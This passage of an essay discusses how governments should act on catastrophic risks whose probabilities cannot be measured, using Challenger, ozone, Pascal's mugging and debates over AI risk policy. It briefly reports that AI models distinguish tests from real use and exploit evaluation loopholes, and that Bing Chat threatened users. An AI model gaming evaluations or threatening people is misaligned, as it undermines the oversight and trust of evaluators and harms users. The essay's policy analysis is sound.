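An existential catastrophe would also leave nobody to add it to the list. Imagine many civilisations that each face five feared risks, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real and fatal. About 59 per cent of the civilisations survive, and their historians all record five false alarms. If the chance were 30 per cent, only about 17 per cent would survive, but their historians would record the same thing. This matters most for a danger like the burning atmosphere, where a mistake would have become apparent only during the test, and much less for asteroids and ozone,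 which people could discover while there was still time to act.

When people acted on a warning, the later absence of disaster is weak evidence about whether the fear was justified. Garfinkel's definition of a major risk refers to what would happen by default, so the right comparison is with a world in which people ignored the warning. For ozone, Newman and his colleagues' model makes that comparison fairly clear. For famine, the result depends on whether plant breeders and governments would have done the same work without being afraid, which nobody can measure.

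Few people wrote down probabilities before the older studies began, so historians have to judge from memoirs and official reports how worried people were. Parry and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before the respondents knew the trial's results. If researchers did the same for every proposed catastrophe they were about to study, including those that people later lost interest in, they would eventually have a record of cases that were not chosen in hindsight.

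## Can a risk that cannot be measured still justify action?

Governments, companies and scientists have to decide what to do about feared catastrophes long before anyone has a good record of how often such fears prove right. They don't always need a reliable probability to decide, because a cheap precaution against a very large loss can be worth taking whether the chance of that loss is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

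### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes how Roger Boisjoly and four fellow engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, argued for hours the day before that it would be too cold to launch. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but they overruled the engineers after one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation.

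Engineers had no measured failure rate for a launch as cold as Challenger's, because no shuttle had ever flown in those conditions. But they had damaged seals from earlier flights and a physical reason to expect cold to make the damage worse. NASA's managers later said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Both figures were for launches in general, so neither gave the risk that morning.

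NASA did not need to know exactly how much the cold raised the chance of disaster to decide whether to delay the launch. Suppose that losing a shuttle costs $2 billion, even without counting the crew, and that waiting for a warmer day costs $1 million. Waiting is then worthwhile if the cold adds more than 1 in 2,000 to the chance of disaster. NASA could have delayed launches for a thousand false alarms and still saved money if the next delay saved a shuttle.

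Price, a philosopher, concludes from such cases that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. About one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI system that might destroy humanity. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price objects that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to show that the risk was low enough to dismiss. His argument is about how strong a case people need before they set a warning aside, and he doesn't claim that the high estimates of the risk are right.

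However, "taking a risk seriously" can mean anything from paying for a study to halting a technology. If delaying the shuttle had cost $1 billion, the delay would have made financial sense only if the cold added more than a 1 in 2 chance of disaster. Price's rule shows that a small chance of a huge loss deserves attention, but whether a precaution is justified also depends on its cost and how well it works.

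### Losses large enough to win any argument

Cremer and Kemp describe a version of Pascal's mugging (the puzzle Karnofsky tried to solve with shrinkage) that involves a reward instead of a threat. A man who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. If the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, he should hand it over as long as the chance that the man is honest is more than 1 in 10¹⁸. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower, the man can promise more days.

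Reasoning about existential risk can take the same form. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ people existing in the future. On that assumption, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would save 10³² lives on average. Any scheme that might have this effect would then seem better than saving a billion people for certain. But nobody could detect so small an effect, or tell whether the scheme would reduce the risk or increase it.

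The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of reasoning an argument from mere possibility, because it draws a conclusion only from the fact that something might happen. He recommends looking for an opposite effect that is just as possible. Pascal might meet a second wizard who punishes people for giving money to the first. He has no better evidence against the second wizard than against the first, so the two possibilities cancel out and he can keep his wallet.

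The O-ring warning passes Hansson's test, because the engineers knew how cold could damage the seals and had no comparable reason to think that a warmer launch would do so. The warning about mirror bacteria also does fairly well. Adamala and colleagues expect other methods to deliver most of the benefits, which weakens the objection that a ban could deprive humanity of a vital medicine. The test is much less decisive for halting AI research. A halt might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay defences against pandemics or leave the research to less careful developers. None of these possibilities is as baseless as the second wizard, so people have to compare them.

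Hansson thinks a mere possibility deserves more weight if, for example, it involves something new, has no clear limits in space or time, or would disturb a complex system like an ecosystem. His test still relies on probability, because calling two possibilities equally credible means comparing how likely they are, even if only roughly.

Price answers Pascal's mugging by relying on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and adds that the estimates for AI are very far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp recognise this as a common answer but object that it sidesteps the problem, because it depends on the estimates being trustworthy and gives no guidance on risks with much lower estimates. They suggest a threshold of plausibility below which researchers would not spend much effort on a danger. Which dangers fall below a purely numerical threshold would vary with how people divide up the risks.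 Researchers who ignored anything below 1 in a million would dismiss 100 separate dangers of 1 in 2 million each, although these add up to about 1 in 20,000.

### One decision under three rules

Most real choices involve neither a wizard nor a precise probability. Imagine a government deciding whether to allow a new kind of laboratory research that would bring benefits worth £20 billion but might cause an accident costing £1,000 billion. Its advisers can say only that the probability of the accident, p, lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. Philosophers call a range like this an imprecise probability. Safeguards would cost £4 billion and prevent 80 per cent of accidents, while a ban would give up the benefits and remove the danger. In billions of pounds, the average results are:

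- going ahead: 20 − 1,000p
- safeguards: 16 − 200p
- a ban: 0

| Probability of an accident | Going ahead | Safeguards | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 15.8 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | −80 | −4 | 0 |

An expected-value rule recommends the option with the best average result, but the government first has to choose a probability, and it can get different figures from the same range. The midpoint of the range in powers of ten is about 1 in 316, and at that probability going ahead is best. If the government instead spreads its credence evenly across the powers of ten and takes the average, the high values pull the result up to about 1.4 per cent, and safeguards are best.

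Under a strict precautionary rule, the government must plan for the worst probability it can't exclude. If that probability is 1 in 10, the rule requires a ban. International agreements usually adopt a milder rule. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under that version, the government would still have to consider whether a ban was worth its cost.

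A third approach is to look for a robust choice, one that does tolerably well across the whole range. Safeguards are never more than £4 billion worse than the best option, while going ahead can be £80 billion worse and a ban nearly £20 billion worse. Safeguards therefore look like the sensible choice here, and the government can choose them without claiming to know the probability.

Even the precautionary and robust rules depend on the highest probability considered credible. If it were 1 in 13 instead of 1 in 10, the precautionary rule would slightly favor safeguards over a ban. If it were 1 in 5, the robust rule would switch to a ban. People who can't agree on a single probability may find it just as hard to agree on the highest credible one.

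If the accident were a thousand times worse, as someone might assume to represent extinction, a ban would be the best option at every probability in the range, including 1 in 10,000. This supports Price's rule, since poor estimates of the probability would no longer affect the choice.

But the example also assumes that a ban removes the danger. If a ban drove the research into secret laboratories and left half the risk in place, safeguards would be better at every probability in the range, because they leave only a fifth of the risk. With stakes this high, knowing what each policy would do would matter more to the government than knowing the exact size of the original risk.

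### What research is worth, and what waiting costs

Research helps a decision-maker only if some result could change the decision. When the accident was a thousand times worse and a ban was certain to work, the government had no reason to pay for a better estimate within the range, because it would have chosen a ban whatever the result.

In the original example, a better estimate would be valuable. Suppose the government thinks the four probabilities in the table are equally likely. Safeguards are then the best choice, worth £10.4 billion on average. If a perfect study revealed the true probability first, the government would go ahead in the two safest cases, use safeguards at 1 in 100 and impose a ban at 1 in 10. It would then gain £13.2 billion on average, so the study is worth up to £2.8 billion. A real study would be worth less, especially if the danger is hard to study, because it might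 leave the range of probabilities nearly as wide as before.

Waiting for the results can cost more than the study is worth. Suppose the study takes two years and the laboratory work lasts ten, with its benefits, costs and dangers spread evenly over that time. Running the laboratories without safeguards during the study would save £0.8 billion but add £4.4 billion in expected losses. That net loss of £3.6 billion is more than even a perfect study is worth. Closing the laboratories for those two years would give up about £2.1 billion. The government does better to introduce safeguards immediately and pay for the study at the same time.

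The ozone case was similar. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Other propellants were available, so the ban cost fairly little. The effects of waiting would have been harder to undo than the ban, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. The government acted without a settled estimate of the risk, but it started with spray cans, where switching was cheap, and left most uses of CFCs legal until scientists knew more.

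### Should estimates of AI risk guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no one has good grounds for the extinction probabilities cited in debates about AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but they see no suitable set of past cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

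Even a good track record can't rule out that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. An examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone who rates every one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent could therefore have an excellent record, though this is no evidence that any particular forecaster exaggerates.

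These objections are about how well the estimates are supported. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the figures are too high, but they don't offer a lower one. They also argue that governments need to justify restrictions to the people those restrictions burden, and that a guess is not a justification. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that fit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

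This last condition is strict enough to exclude safeguards in the laboratory example, because they cost £4 billion and would bring no benefit if the danger were negligible. But safeguards are the most robust choice for a government that can't rule out a serious danger. One reader suggested that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Going ahead without safeguards fails that condition, so neither way of allowing the research satisfies both.

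The same reader noticed a tension in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this. They could reply that predicting the direction of an effect is easier than predicting its size, but they would need evidence for the direction too, and they left that argument for a later essay.

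Another reader pointed out that a policy decision requires an estimate of what the policy would change. For an asteroid, astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such obvious baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable to sell them. An estimated 5 per cent chance of extinction doesn't show whether a new rule would lower the risk to 4 per cent, leave it unchanged or raise it.

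Price places the burden of proof on people who dismiss a possible catastrophe, because wrongly ignoring it could be disastrous, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The right comparison depends on the policy. Asking a company to report accidents is like keeping a patient in for tests. Shutting the company down requires a much stronger case, just as a surgeon needs more than a report of chest pain before operating.

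### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act on AI risks. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

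Waiting for evidence may not produce it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A government that waited for a clear test result before acting might never get one, even if the danger were real.

Some companies have already acted on a risk they had not measured. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A later laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, but that doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, because the developers didn't have the results when they made the decision.

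### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry that a high standard of evidence will lead governments to neglect dangers that are hard to measure. For instance, researchers can easily test whether a language model openly insults a group, but subtler bias in the way it describes people is harder to detect. Companies also withhold evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining what went wrong.

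Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on using a model in a certain way, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these help governments learn about the risks. Their list of 15 measures includes registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, paying outsiders to assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. Their argument is about both how well risk estimates are supported and whether to act, since the rules are meant to improve the evidence for later decisions.

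This approach avoids much of the dispute between Price and his opponents, because a government can require incident reports without believing that extinction is likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which tries to summarise what AI researchers worldwide agree on, also recommends reporting by leading developers as a way for governments to help research. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to respond faster to new evidence.

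Regulation can be more burdensome than Casper and colleagues suggest. They call the unnecessary paperwork from a registration rule practically negligible compared with the dangers. That is plausible for a short form, but less so for an independent assessment of every advanced model. They say the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding measures, but smaller companies may not have the staff to do the same.

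They also compare present calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. By 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies were trying to cast doubt on it. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the evidence for existential risk from AI is equally strong or that everyone who asks for more is trying to delay regulation.

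Process rules work best when somebody already has the missing evidence. Microsoft, for example, could have explained Bing Chat's behaviour if a law had required it. No company can report how an unbuilt system will behave, so such rules would help less with the later steps of Carlsmith's argument. Incident reports could still show whether the early steps were becoming more plausible.

### When the response does harm

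Cremer and Kemp object to the use of expected value in studying existential risk, because the method works worst when probabilities are small and very uncertain. It also requires a value for each outcome, including futures that people value differently. They fear that a precise-looking result will hide both the guess about probability and the author's moral preferences. They question both the support for the estimates and the method of deciding, but this doesn't imply that the risks are low.

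Cremer and Kemp also argue that people can make a catastrophe more likely by trying to prevent one. They call this response risk. During the Cold War, the fear of a sudden nuclear attack helped justify giving the American president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. They criticise Bostrom's discussion of a world in which some new technology would devastate civilisation by default. One protection he considered was to have everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could stop dangerous projects, but an autocrat could use the same system to stay in power.

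A permanent dictatorship can count as an existential catastrophe, so a calculation of existential risk has to include it. If worldwide surveillance cut the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent but added a 2 per cent risk of permanent dictatorship, it would increase the total existential risk. Both effects would be hard to estimate, so a supporter of surveillance couldn't fairly count the first and dismiss the second as speculative.

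Cremer and Kemp still favour strong action in some cases. They think researchers have dismissed bans on dangerous technologies too quickly, and they cite a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification as evidence that governments can stop a line of research. One treaty is weak evidence that a ban on AI would work, especially since weather modification may have had less military and commercial value than AI. The bans they propose would also create risks of their own, such as secret development or the loss of useful protections.

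They want groups of ordinary citizens to deliberate about such policies, because everyone would bear the consequences and experts have no special authority over how much risk is worth accepting. In the laboratory example, a citizens' assembly could decide how much of the £20 billion to give up for a safer world. It would still have to ask engineers whether the safeguards prevented 80 per cent of accidents.
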